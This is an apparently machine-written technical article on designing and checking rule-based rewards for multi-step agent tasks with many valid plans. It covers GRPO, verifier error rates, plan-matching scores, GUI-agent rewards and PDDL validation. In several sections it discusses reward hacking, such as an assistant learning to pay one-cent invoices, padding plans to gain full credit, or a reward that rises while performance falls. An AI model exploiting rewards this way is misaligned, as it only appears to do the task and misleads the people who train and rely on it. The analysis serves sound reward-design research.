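# Rule-based rewards for multi-step tasks with many valid plans: design, misspecification and checking

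## Multi-step tasks with many right answers, and how a reward scores them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and then scoring how well it did with a number called the reward. Training makes the behaviour that earns high rewards more common. In many systems, a separate neural network trained on human ratings computes the reward. A rule-based reward instead comes from fixed, hand-written rules. These might compare an answer with an answer key, run code against tests, or check whether a meeting is in a calendar.

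Such rules are easy to write when a task has one right answer. But many useful tasks take several steps and have many correct solutions. A program that compares the agent's work with a single reference answer will reject good work that differs from it, and a looser program may reward bad work.

As an example, suppose a language model works as an office assistant with access to a calendar, an address book, a mail service and a payment system. Its user gives it three unrelated errands, each with two steps: find a free room (A1) and book it (A2), look up an address (B1) and send a letter there (B2), and read an invoice (C1) and pay it (C2).

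The state is the current situation, which here means the steps the assistant has taken and what its tools returned. An action is something the assistant can do next, such as call the booking system. The policy is its rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means a probability for every possible next action. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions of the remaining terms. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards produced by running the policy. Its return is the sum of those rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its average return, and a reward function ranks policies by their value. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to complete a task, whether the assistant writes it out in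 advance or produces it step by step.

For language models, these terms apply at two scales. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, treat the preceding text as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts training on single responses, where the episode ends once the model answers, with training on tasks where the model acts many times in an environment it only partly sees. The office assistant is a many-step case, and its actions are tool calls.

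The reward can arrive at the end of the trajectory or along the way. If it arrives only at the end, every earlier step earns zero and the return scores the trajectory as a whole. *AppCopilot* (2025), which describes an agent that operates mobile phones, takes roughly this approach. It lets the model choose its own actions and scores the outcome instead of supplying a right answer for each step, arguing that success in a long task depends on the whole sequence and seldom on any one action.

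### Ninety correct orders

Nobody can book a room before finding one, or pay the right amount before reading the invoice. The errands are otherwise unrelated, so nothing else constrains the order of the steps.

Six different steps have 6! = 720 possible orders. A1 comes before A2 in half of them, B1 before B2 in half of those, and C1 before C2 in half of what remains. That leaves an eighth of 720, or 6!/(2!·2!·2!) = 90. The assistant can finish one errand before starting the next (A1 A2 B1 B2 C1 C2). It can gather all its information before acting (A1 B1 C1 A2 B2 C2), or leave the room half arranged while it deals with everything else (A1 C1 C2 B1 B2 A2). All of these are valid plans because the assistant can carry them out and they do what the user meant.

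At any moment each errand is untouched, half done or finished, so there are only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. The 90 orders are different routes through those states, and they all end in the same one, with the room booked, the letter sent and the invoice paid.

Listing the valid orders would be feasible here, but a fourth errand of the same kind raises the number to 2,520, and a fifth raises it to 113,400. The count also leaves out a real assistant's other freedoms, such as choosing another equally suitable room or checking an address twice.

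### Learning from a group of attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method that matters most for what follows. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the agent, to predict how much reward an attempt will bring. GRPO drops that network and instead compares the agent's attempts with one another.

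For each task the current policy makes a group of G attempts, and the reward gives each a score r. The algorithm then works out an advantage for every attempt:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an attempt's actions more probable if the attempt scores above the group's mean (a positive advantage) and less probable if it scores below (a negative advantage). Two mechanisms keep the changes small. One removes the incentive to shift an attempt's probability beyond a set ratio in a single update, and the other penalises the policy for drifting far from an earlier copy of itself. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 guide to this kind of training, treats the many later versions of GRPO as the same algorithm with one or two parts swapped, so this outline applies to most of them.

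Suppose the office assistant makes 16 attempts, the group size that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If four attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is about +3.87. A rare pass is therefore reinforced strongly, whether the attempt really succeeded or was scored wrongly. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

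GRPO can score whole plans as easily as answers to arithmetic problems. *PEARL* (2026), a system for tasks that need several tools in succession, samples a group of different plans for each request and makes the ones with above-average reward more likely. It compares each plan only with others for the same request, so an easy request does not outweigh a hard one.

The reward therefore affects training only through comparisons between attempts in the same group. Adding 10 points to every attempt in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. But if the rule scores a bad plan above a good one in the same group, training favors the bad plan.

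### False negatives and false positives

The verifier is the program that decides whether a plan or its result passes. It produces a false negative when it rejects a valid plan or gives it too little reward, and a false positive when it rewards a plan that fails the intended task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) measures the false-negative rate as the fraction of correct attempts that the verifier rejects, and the false-positive rate as the fraction of incorrect attempts that it accepts.

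In the errands example, suppose the assistant takes each of the six steps once, every step works, and only the order varies. Then 90 orders are valid and 630 are not.

| Rule for passing | Orders accepted | Valid orders rejected (of 90) | Invalid orders accepted (of 630) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches A1 A2 B1 B2 C1 C2 exactly | 1 | 89 | 0 |
| Finishes each errand before starting another | 6 | 84 | 0 |
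| Contains all six steps | 720 | 0 | 630 |
| Contains all six steps, with A1 before A2 | 360 | 0 | 270 |
| Contains all six steps, with every errand in order | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The exact match never rewards a bad order, but its false-negative rate is 99%. The checklist in the third row never rejects a good order, but it accepts every bad one. If a designer notices the problem with the room and adds a check for that errand alone, the false-positive rate is still 43%.

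These rates weight all 720 orders equally, but no real policy produces them equally often. An assistant that already works errand by errand will never produce any of the 84 false negatives in the second row. The error rate in training depends on which plans the policy produces, and those change as it learns.

The last row looks perfect only because the table covers just the order of steps. An assistant could take all six steps in a permitted order and still book a room that is too small or send a blank letter. Ray's experiments show how easily a verifier misses such errors. One tested a deliberately buggy checker of tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate software. The checker looked for the required fields but ignored much else, including whether the call named the right tool or held the right values. It accepted about 87% of the wrong calls that Ray generated. A stricter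 version accepted none of them. But nearly all multi-step tasks allow several valid formats, and Ray warns that too much strictness raises false negatives in such tasks.

### A flaw in the reward and a habit of the agent

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes "misspecification" from "reward hacking", terms that people often use interchangeably. It calls a reward misspecified to the extent that the reward fails to match its designer's preferences, and defines reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting that mismatch. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) likewise describe reward hacking as agents exploiting gaps in a reward.

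Suppose the rule for the invoice checks only for a payment record with the right invoice number, so a payment of one cent would pass. The rule has this flaw from the day someone writes it, even if no assistant ever pays one cent. If the assistant does so once by accident, the verifier has produced a false positive. If training turns one-cent payments into a habit because they score, the assistant is hacking the reward. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimiser doesn't need to represent the evaluator's weakness, since keeping whatever scores well is enough. Wahi also notes that a score that is off by the same constant everywhere does no harm, because it still ranks every output correctly.

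Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete, but it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. This comparison assumes that the robot picks a definite set of rooms. If policies can mix their choices at random in any proportion, a reward is not hackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another.

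By this test, even the exact-match rule for the errands is hackable, although it has no false positives among the 720 orders. An assistant that follows the reference order half the time and botches the errands otherwise scores 0.5, while one that always completes them in some other valid order scores 0, so the rule scores the worse assistant higher. Still, the assistant with the highest possible score always follows the reference order and always completes the errands, so training that succeeds completely would do no harm beyond teaching only one of the 90 valid orders. A rule is hackable in this sense if some change in the assistant's behavior would raise its score while making it worse at the task. Whether training leads to such a change is an empirical question.

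### Why rules spread, and what people claim for them

Hand-written rewards have been used since the start of reinforcement learning, and for a long time they had a poor reputation. Skalse and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* observes that many agents trained on hard-coded rewards learned to hack them, and that rewards learned from human feedback at least avoid the most obvious mistakes.

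The reputation of rule-based rewards improved with reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. The training recipe Tülu 3 gave the approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, credits the approach's prominence to the success of DeepSeek-R1. Its developers first trained a version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with two equally weighted rules. One checked the final answer, or ran submitted code against tests, and the other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right markers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, which required no human-written examples of reasoning.

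Rule-based rewards are appealing partly because they can score an answer without prescribing how to reach it. A hard math problem has many valid solutions that end in the same number, and a program that checks only that number accepts them all. An office assistant's work doesn't end in such a number, so the designer has to decide what to check instead.

The developers said they avoided neural reward models because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing. (*DeepSeekMath*, a year earlier, had used GRPO with a learned reward model.) The common view that grew out of this work is that rule-based rewards are cheap, easy to interpret and hard to game. In a table of trade-offs, Pan, Liang and Lin rate rules low for annotation cost, high for interpretability and low for hacking risk, compared with medium hacking risk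 for learned reward models. The main drawback they list for rules is sparseness, because a pass-or-fail verdict at the end gives the agent little information about where it went wrong.

Papers differ in how strongly they claim that rule-based rewards resist gaming. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a reward assigned by a model is more open to exploitation than one that comes from predefined rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) goes further and calls rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate the risk because a model "cannot trick a compiler".

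The comparison is fairly well supported where a rule matches a final answer against a key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a test on a standard set of mathematics problems. In that test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also found that rules tend to err by rejecting correct answers and that learned verifiers are easier to hack.

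The absolute version of the claim is much weaker. It is hard to get a compiler to accept a program that doesn't compile, but a program that compiles may still fail at its task. Every rule checks a property that stands in for what the designer wanted, and checking that property more accurately doesn't close the gap between the two. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, and that rules which test a stand-in property can err by accepting outputs they should reject. Their search, which ran to September 2026, found no study of how verifier errors affect a model trained on long tasks with many actions. Most of the evidence that rules are reliable comes from mathematics, where a rule can check a short final answer. How far that evidence applies to plans has to be settled separately for each kind of plan.

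The kinds of rule-based reward used for multi-step tasks are similarity to a reference plan, step and goal checks, end-state checks, constraint scores, progress credit, ordering rules, and preferences among valid plans. A single reward may add up several of these.

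## Scoring a plan by its likeness to a reference plan

The most direct way to reward a plan is to write one good plan for each task and score the agent by how closely its plan matches. This requires no simulator or description of what the actions do. Recorded demonstrations supply many reference plans, and comparing two lists of steps takes almost no computation. But the score can be low for a valid plan that differs greatly from the reference and high for a broken plan that closely resembles it.

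### Five ways to compare two plans

Let the reference plan have steps y₁, …, yₙ and the agent's plan have steps x₁, …, xₘ.

- Exact match is 1 if m = n and xᵢ = yᵢ for every i, and 0 otherwise.
- Position-by-position match is the number of positions i where xᵢ = yᵢ, divided by n.
- Prefix match is k/n, where k is the number of steps that agree before the first disagreement.
- LCS match is L/n, where L is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed.
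- Set overlap ignores order. If X and Y are the sets of distinct steps in the two plans, it is |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|, the number of steps they share divided by the number that appear in either.

A program finds L by filling in a table. The entry L(i, j) is the length of the longest common subsequence of the agent's first i steps and the reference's first j steps. If i or j is 0, L(i, j) is 0. If xᵢ = yⱼ, it is L(i−1, j−1) + 1. Otherwise it is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). The last entry, L(m, n), is L.

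Suppose the reference plan for the office assistant's errands is A1 A2 B1 B2 C1 C2. One plan does the errands in reverse order, paying the invoice first and booking the room last, and it is valid. Another follows the reference for four steps and then pays the invoice before reading it.

| Score | C1 C2 B1 B2 A1 A2 (valid) | A1 A2 B1 B2 C2 C1 (invalid) | Valid orders scoring below the invalid plan (of 90) |
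|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position by position | 2/6 | 4/6 | 86 |
| Prefix | 0 | 4/6 | 89 |
| LCS | 2/6 | 5/6 | 79 |
| Set overlap | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Position, prefix and LCS matching all score the invalid plan above the valid one. The last column shows that the valid plan's low scores are typical, since a valid order drawn at random from the 90 agrees with the reference at only 1.2 of the six positions on average. Exact match and set overlap avoid this error only because they give both plans the same score. If a GRPO group contained just these two attempts, position, prefix or LCS matching would give the invalid plan an advantage of +1 and the valid plan −1, so training would teach the assistant to pay before reading.

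Extra steps also affect the scores differently. Suppose the assistant first checks the user's calendar for clashes and then follows the reference exactly. The check shifts every reference step one place later, so the position and prefix scores both fall to 0, while the LCS score stays at 6/6.

LCS matching divides by the length of the reference, so extra steps never lower the score. An assistant that follows the reference and then pays the invoice a second time still gets 6/6. An assistant that doesn't know the right order could go through all six steps six times and also get full marks, because that 36-step plan contains every possible order as a subsequence. A designer can fix this by dividing by the length of the longer plan, or by capping the length, as VIKI-R, another robot-planning system, does.

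### Results with position and LCS matching

*PEARL* uses position matching. Its planner writes the whole plan before anything runs, giving a tool and a short instruction for each step. A separate model then carries out the plan. Each step earns 1/n if its tool matches the tool at the same position in the reference. The reward ignores the instruction, so "book the largest room" and "book the smallest room" earn the same.

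Steps beyond the end of the reference earn nothing under this reward, which *PEARL* describes as a penalty on plans that are too long. But these steps don't lower the score, so a plan that matches a six-step reference and then adds a harmful seventh step still scores 1.

Even so, position matching worked far better in the paper's own test than rewarding only a correct final answer. On ToolHop, a set of 995 questions that each take about four tool calls, the system trained with position matching answered 56.5% correctly, compared with 23.4% when the planner was rewarded only for the final answer. A model of the same size that only imitated worked solutions reached 46.2%. Position matching probably helped because it gives the planner feedback on every step, while the final answer gives it very little. ToolHop also suits the method because its questions require chains of tool calls. Where each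 call needs the result of the one before, only one order works, so there are few valid plans for the rule to reject. The three errands allow many more valid plans, so this result is weak evidence for using position matching on tasks like them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboGPT-R1*, used LCS to train a small vision-language model to plan household chores for a simulated robot. They wanted a score that depends on order, since a plan that puts an apple down before picking it up has the right actions but still fails. They rejected exact match as too rigid for plans with dozens of steps, and prefix matching because it gives no credit for recovering after an early mistake. The LCS score made up 80% of their reward, and the rest checked the plan's format and whether its actions were on the robot's list.

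They then compared three likeness scores, using the same starting model, data, amount of training and format check for each. The table gives success rates on EB-ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks.

| Reward for accuracy | All tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 42.0% | 26% |
| Position by position | 43.7% | 20% |
| Prefix | 48.3% | 34% |
| LCS | 55.3% | 50% |

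LCS did best, and its lead over prefix matching was largest on long tasks, where an early detour lowers a prefix score the most. Position matching made the robot worse at long tasks than before. The benchmark has six groups of tasks, and every group's score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 tasks in each. If so, LCS beat prefix matching by about 21 tasks out of 300, eight of them long. This is decent evidence that LCS is the better likeness score for such plans. But Liu and colleagues did not test a reward that accepts any valid plan, so we can't tell how much worse the robot did because it learned from a single reference.

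### Grading screen actions one at a time

Some agents operate a phone or computer through its graphical user interface (GUI). They look at a screenshot and choose an action, such as clicking a point or typing text. Designers often score these agents one action at a time. The training program shows the agent a state from a recorded demonstration, samples several next actions, and compares each with the demonstrator's next action. The agent never carries out these actions, so training needs no live phone or website.

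Because the agent always starts from the demonstrator's state, an early detour can't misalign every later step, as it can in position matching. But a state often allows more than one good action. The reference demonstration for the errands passes through six states before it finishes, and in four of them the assistant could just as well switch to a different errand. The rule would give it no reward for doing so.

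Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call such a reward partially verifiable. For a state s, let A\*(s) be the set of valid actions, meaning those that correctly advance the task, and let ã(s) be the one that the demonstrator chose. The reward for an action a is

r(s, a) = 1 if a = ã(s), and 0 otherwise.

Under this definition, the rule produces false negatives but no false positives. An action that earns a reward of 1 is valid because it matches the demonstrator's action, which belongs to A\*(s), but A\*(s) may also contain other actions, which would earn 0.

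Matching rules used in practice are looser than the definition. Yang and colleagues count an action as correct if it has the right type, any click lands inside the demonstrator's target, and any typed text has a word-level F1 score above 0.5. This score combines the share of the agent's words that are in the demonstrator's text with the share of the demonstrator's words that are in the agent's. If the demonstrator typed "pay invoice 4417" and the agent types "pay invoice 4471", the F1 score is 0.67, so the wrong invoice number passes.

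*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a method for training screen agents that uses an even looser rule. It accepts any typed text as a match, whatever the words, and any click within 5% of the screen's width and height of the demonstrator's. Neighbouring buttons can be closer together than that. Demonstrations also contain mistakes. Yang and colleagues estimate that roughly 20% of the action types and locations in AndroidControl, a public collection of phone demonstrations, are wrong, so they filtered their training data.

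### From matching actions to finishing tasks

An agent's matching score on recorded states is only useful if it predicts whether the agent will finish tasks by itself. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound that connects the two:

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M_off − η)

- J is the probability that the agent completes the task when it acts for itself.
- H is the maximum number of steps it may take.
- M_off is the offline score, the average probability that the agent gives to the demonstrator's action in the recorded states.
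- η is the average probability that it gives to other valid actions in those states.
- C measures how far the states the agent reaches differ from the recorded ones. For each step number and each state, divide the probability that the agent is in that state at that step by the state's share of the recordings. C is the largest of these ratios.

The proof starts with the recorded states, where the agent picks an invalid action with average probability 1 − M_off − η. In the states the agent reaches by itself, that probability is at most C times as large. Over H steps, the chance of at least one invalid action is therefore at most H · C · (1 − M_off − η). The proof assumes that every failed run contains an invalid action, so the chance of failure has the same upper bound. It also assumes that the agent never reaches a state missing from the recordings.

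Suppose a task allows 10 steps, C is 1, and the agent picks the demonstrator's action 80% of the time. If it picks another valid action 15% of the time, the bound is 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so it completes at least half its tasks. If it picks another valid action only 5% of the time, the bound is 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, which is vacuous because a probability can't be negative. The two agents have the same matching score but differ in η, which the rule can't measure.

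Setting C to 1 is also optimistic. Yang and colleagues treat the agent's history as part of the state, so a state from step 3 can't recur at step 7. If every recording has 10 steps, a tenth of the recorded states come from step 3, while an agent at step 3 is always in a step-3 state. C is then at least 10, and the bound is above zero only if the agent picks invalid actions less than 1% of the time. The formula is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for predicting performance.

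A worse agent can even have a higher matching score. In an example from the same paper, success depends on one decision with three options: the demonstrator's action, another valid action and an invalid one. The first agent picks these with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the second with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The second agent's matching score is twice as high, but it succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the first.

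### Two ways to limit the damage

The first remedy in *GUI-Libra* is GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Many recent training recipes drop this penalty. Yang and colleagues argue that screen agents need it because their earlier copy has learned to imitate the demonstrations, and staying near it limits both unknowns in the bound.

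If the earlier copy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of at least 1 − δ, and the KL divergence is at most ε in every state, then η is at most δ + √(ε/2). With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, η can't exceed 0.10. A similar formula limits C, but it divides by the share of the rarest recorded state, so it is very loose when nearly every screenshot is unique. The penalty makes the matching score a better guide by holding the agent close to the demonstrator, but it gives no credit for other valid actions.

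Yang and colleagues tested several strengths of the penalty on a model with 3 billion parameters. They measured success on 115 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs on simulated phones and checks the device's final state; the other task would not start. With no penalty, the agent completed 21.7% of the tasks. A penalty weight of 0.001 raised this to 25.2%, a gain of four tasks, but weights of 0.01 and 0.05 gave 21.7% and 20.0%.

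There is better evidence that the penalty makes matching scores more predictive. Across saved versions of the 3B and 7B models, matching score correlated with success on AndroidWorld at 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. Without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while results on both recorded and live tasks got worse, which Yang and colleagues describe as a form of reward hacking.

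They also trained models on a simpler task, clicking the screen element that a sentence describes. Each description has one right target, and leaving out the penalty did no harm, which fits their explanation. But the task also takes only one step, so the test can't separate the effect of having several right answers from the effect of errors that build up over many steps.

Their second remedy reduces the punishment for a mismatch, since a mismatch may be a valid alternative. They multiply every negative advantage by

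λ = min(λ₀ + κp, 1)

where p is the share of attempts in the group that match the demonstrator, and λ₀ and κ are constants. For the 4B model, λ₀ is 0.5 and κ is 1.5. If one attempt in a group of eight matches, λ is about 0.69, and the advantage of each mismatch shrinks from −0.38 to −0.26. Once three or more match, λ reaches 1 and mismatches get their full punishment. The reasoning is that when the policy mostly agrees with the demonstrator, the remaining mismatches are more likely to be real errors. A policy that is simply bad at the task also matches rarely, though, so the formula goes easy on its mistakes as well.

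The evidence for this change is thin. It raised the 4B model's success rate from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld, again a difference of four tasks, and from 22.2% to 24.4% on a set of web tasks. Yang and colleagues tested the change by itself only on this model, and they report that it is sensitive to the choice of constants, which they set separately for each model size. For the 7B model, λ₀ was 1.4 and κ was −0.5. With eight attempts, those values leave every mismatch at full weight unless seven of the eight match, and even then they reduce the weight by less than 4%.

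### Accepting more than one answer

Neither remedy tells the agent which other actions are valid. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGUI*, tackled that problem directly by building a data set with about 11,000 annotations that list several valid actions, which people had verified, for the same recorded state. To make a new folder, for instance, a user can right-click, click a toolbar icon or press a keyboard shortcut. The rule compares the agent's action with every action on the list and keeps the best score:

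R(a) = the largest value of φ(a, a\*) over all listed actions a\*

Here φ measures how well two actions agree in type, position and text.

Before reinforcement learning, a 2B model completed 11.6% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of live desktop tasks. GRPO with a single accepted answer per state cut that to 6.6%, while GRPO with the full lists of accepted answers gave 11.8%. So on this benchmark the longer lists mostly prevented harm. On LiteGUI's own benchmark they also brought a gain: the model started at 55.9%, fell to 52.9% with single answers and rose to 60.6% with the lists. All figures are averages of five runs. They are the clearest sign among these studies that false negatives can leave an agent worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

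The same idea would fix the scores for whole plans. If the reference set held all 90 valid orders of the errands and the assistant's plan were scored against the closest one, every valid order would score 1 and every invalid order would score less. Making the list is the hard part. Wu and colleagues call theirs a finite approximation, and their project took 120 hours of human work. A formal plan validator can work out the valid actions automatically, but only if someone has first written a precise model of the task.

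### Replacing the rule with a learned judge

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops matching altogether, because matching can penalize valid alternatives and because it leaves too little data. A matching rule needs a trusted action to compare with, so it can only use states from successful runs. When an agent fails most of its tasks, most of its experience goes unused, including the states where it most needs to learn how to recover.

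Their reward comes from a process reward model, a learned model that judges single steps. The agent first works on live websites, and the system saves the states it reaches, whether or not it ends up with the right answer. For each saved state, the agent proposes several actions. The judge is given the task, the history and a screenshot with the proposed target marked on it, and decides whether the action is correct. The agent doesn't carry out the proposed actions, so the judge has to predict their effects.

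For comparison, He and colleagues trained agents with a matching rule modelled on the one in *GUI-Libra*. The rule used the agent's own successful runs as references. The table shows success rates on three sets of live web tasks, as judged by GPT-5.

| Model and reward | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| 4B, matching rule | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
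| 4B, learned judge | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| 8B, before training | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| 8B, matching rule | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| 8B, learned judge | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

The judge did better than the rule in five of the six comparisons and slightly worse in the sixth. The rule still improved every model a good deal, so a partially verifiable reward can teach useful behavior.

Fairer verdicts seem to explain only a small part of the judge's lead. In a separate test on WebVoyager, He and colleagues gave both kinds of reward the same states, all from successful runs. The rule again reached 34.7%, while two judges reached 36.6% and 36.8%, a gain of about 2 points compared with 7.7 in the full system. Most of the rest probably comes from the extra states that the judge makes usable.

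The judge can also reject valid actions. Its instructions are to mark an action as incorrect if a strictly better one exists, so a sound but slightly slow step can fail. In the separate test, GPT-5-mini was the stricter of the two judges, giving an average reward of around 0.5, while a 4B model gave more than 0.7. The agents trained with each judge performed about equally well, which He and colleagues attribute to GRPO comparing attempts only within a group.

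A learned judge can also approve bad actions much more often than a strict matching rule would. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) compares several models' judgments of single steps with human labels on a benchmark. Two general-purpose screen models, GUI-Owl-7B and GUI-Owl-32B, agreed with the human labels 58% to 63% of the time. People had labelled 35% to 43% of the steps these models approved as bad.

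## Checking a plan step by step against a formal model of the task

A matching rule can't identify other plans that would have worked, and people can list only so many alternatives by hand. With a formal model of the task, no list is needed, because the designer writes down what each action requires and changes, and a program checks whether a given plan succeeds. Any plan that succeeds in the model passes, even if it barely resembles the one the designer had in mind.

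### Describing a task in PDDL

Researchers usually write such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL model has two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The problem file names the particular objects and gives the initial state and the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a "drive" action, defined once for all trucks and cities, that moves a truck from one city to a connected one.

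The office assistant's errands need only six actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A1, find a free room | none | room found |
| A2, book it | room found | room booked |
| B1, look up the address | none | address found |
| B2, send the letter | address found | letter sent |
| C1, read the invoice | none | invoice read |
| C2, pay it | invoice read | invoice paid |

None of these facts is true at the start. The goal is that the room is booked, the letter sent and the invoice paid.

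Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe the validator that most later work uses. VAL checked several thousand plans for the third International Planning Competition, where research groups test their planning programs against each other. It works by simulating the plan. Let S₀ be the set of facts that are true at the start, and let a₁, …, aₙ be the plan's actions. For each action in turn, VAL checks that the preconditions of aᵢ hold in Sᵢ₋₁ and then computes the next state:

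Sᵢ = (Sᵢ₋₁ minus the facts that aᵢ makes false) plus the facts that aᵢ makes true

A plan is executable if each action's preconditions hold just before that action is applied. It is valid if it is executable and the final state Sₙ satisfies the goal.

In the plan A1 C1 C2 B1 B2 A2, A1 has no precondition and adds "room found". C1 adds "invoice read", which C2 needs, and B1 likewise adds the fact that B2 needs. "Room found" is still true when A2 runs last, so the booking goes through and all three goal facts hold. In the plan A1 A2 B1 B2 C2 C1, the simulation stops at the fifth step because "invoice read" is not yet true. Position, prefix and LCS matching all scored this plan above a valid one. VAL accepts exactly the 90 valid orders of the six steps and rejects the other 630, without the designer having to count them.

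Validating a plan takes one pass through it, whereas finding a plan may require searching an enormous number of possibilities. This speed matters for GRPO, which scores several attempts at every task. VAL can also report which action failed and which facts would have to change for that action to work, so a reward can treat different kinds of failure differently.

### Four questions to ask of a plan

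A task may ask for more than a plan that works. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoReasoning*, built three kinds of planning exercise for language models, one of which has a variant that asks for the best plan. Each has its own rule for passing:

- To generate a plan, the model may submit anything that VAL accepts.
- To generate an optimal plan, it must submit one that VAL accepts and whose cost equals the best possible. A conventional planning program, Fast Downward, works out the best cost.
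- To complete a partial plan, it must submit a plan that VAL accepts and that keeps all the given actions in their exact positions.
- To reorder a shuffled plan, it must submit a plan that VAL accepts and that uses the given actions, with none missing and none added.

If the model included checking the calendar as an action, only the first rule would let the assistant do it before finding a room. The optimality rule would reject this extra step but still accept all 90 orders of the errands, because it compares the plans' costs rather than their actions. The reordering rule would accept only those same 90 orders.

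*ProtoReasoning* used these rules to choose training examples for a model to imitate, not as a reward. The model tried each problem ten times, and the developers dropped problems that it always or never solved. This and later filtering cut 34,123 planning problems to 2,424. After training on these and 4,196 logic problems, a model with 150 billion parameters improved from 46.7% to 53.0% on a planning test. The developers added both sets at the same time, so the planning problems' share of the gain is unknown.

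### Training on VAL's verdicts

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used VAL's result as a reward. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to imitate a conventional planner's plans on 40,000 examples, 4,000 from each of ten domains, such as stacking blocks or parking cars. After three passes through the data, 82.9% of the model's plans for new problems in these domains were valid, but none of its plans were valid for 500 problems from two domains it had not seen.

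Two variants tested what the model had learned. Replacing the meaningful names of actions and objects with codes such as "a_0" lowered the average to 71.4%, and the score in one domain, Maintenance, from 98% to 0%. Writing the plans in a more compact format, without step numbers or brackets, lowered the average to 72.2%. Neither change affects which plans are valid, so the model relied heavily on names and formatting.

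Belcamino and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model trained for one epoch to imitate compact plans. At that point, 51.9% of its plans were valid. After half an epoch of GRPO with groups of three attempts, the rate was 80.1%, and in the final results it was 78.1%. The table compares this model with the two trained only by imitation.

| Valid plans | Imitation, standard format (3 epochs) | Imitation, compact format (3 epochs) | Imitation, then VAL reward, compact format (1 epoch each) |
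|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90% | 4% | 92% |
| Satellite | 16% | 16% | 34% |
| Parking | 56% | 62% | 14% |
| Other seven domains | 95.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| All ten | 82.9% | 72.2% | 78.1% |
| Two unseen domains | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the compact format, training with the VAL reward scored 5.9 points higher than further imitation, but that lead comes entirely from Blocksworld. Across the other nine domains, imitation averaged 79.8% and the VAL reward 76.6%. The model's Blocksworld scores are also erratic. With imitation in the standard format, they went from 96% to 50% to 90% over three epochs. All the results come from single runs. They show that a validator's verdict can replace reference plans after some initial training, but they are weak evidence that it works better.

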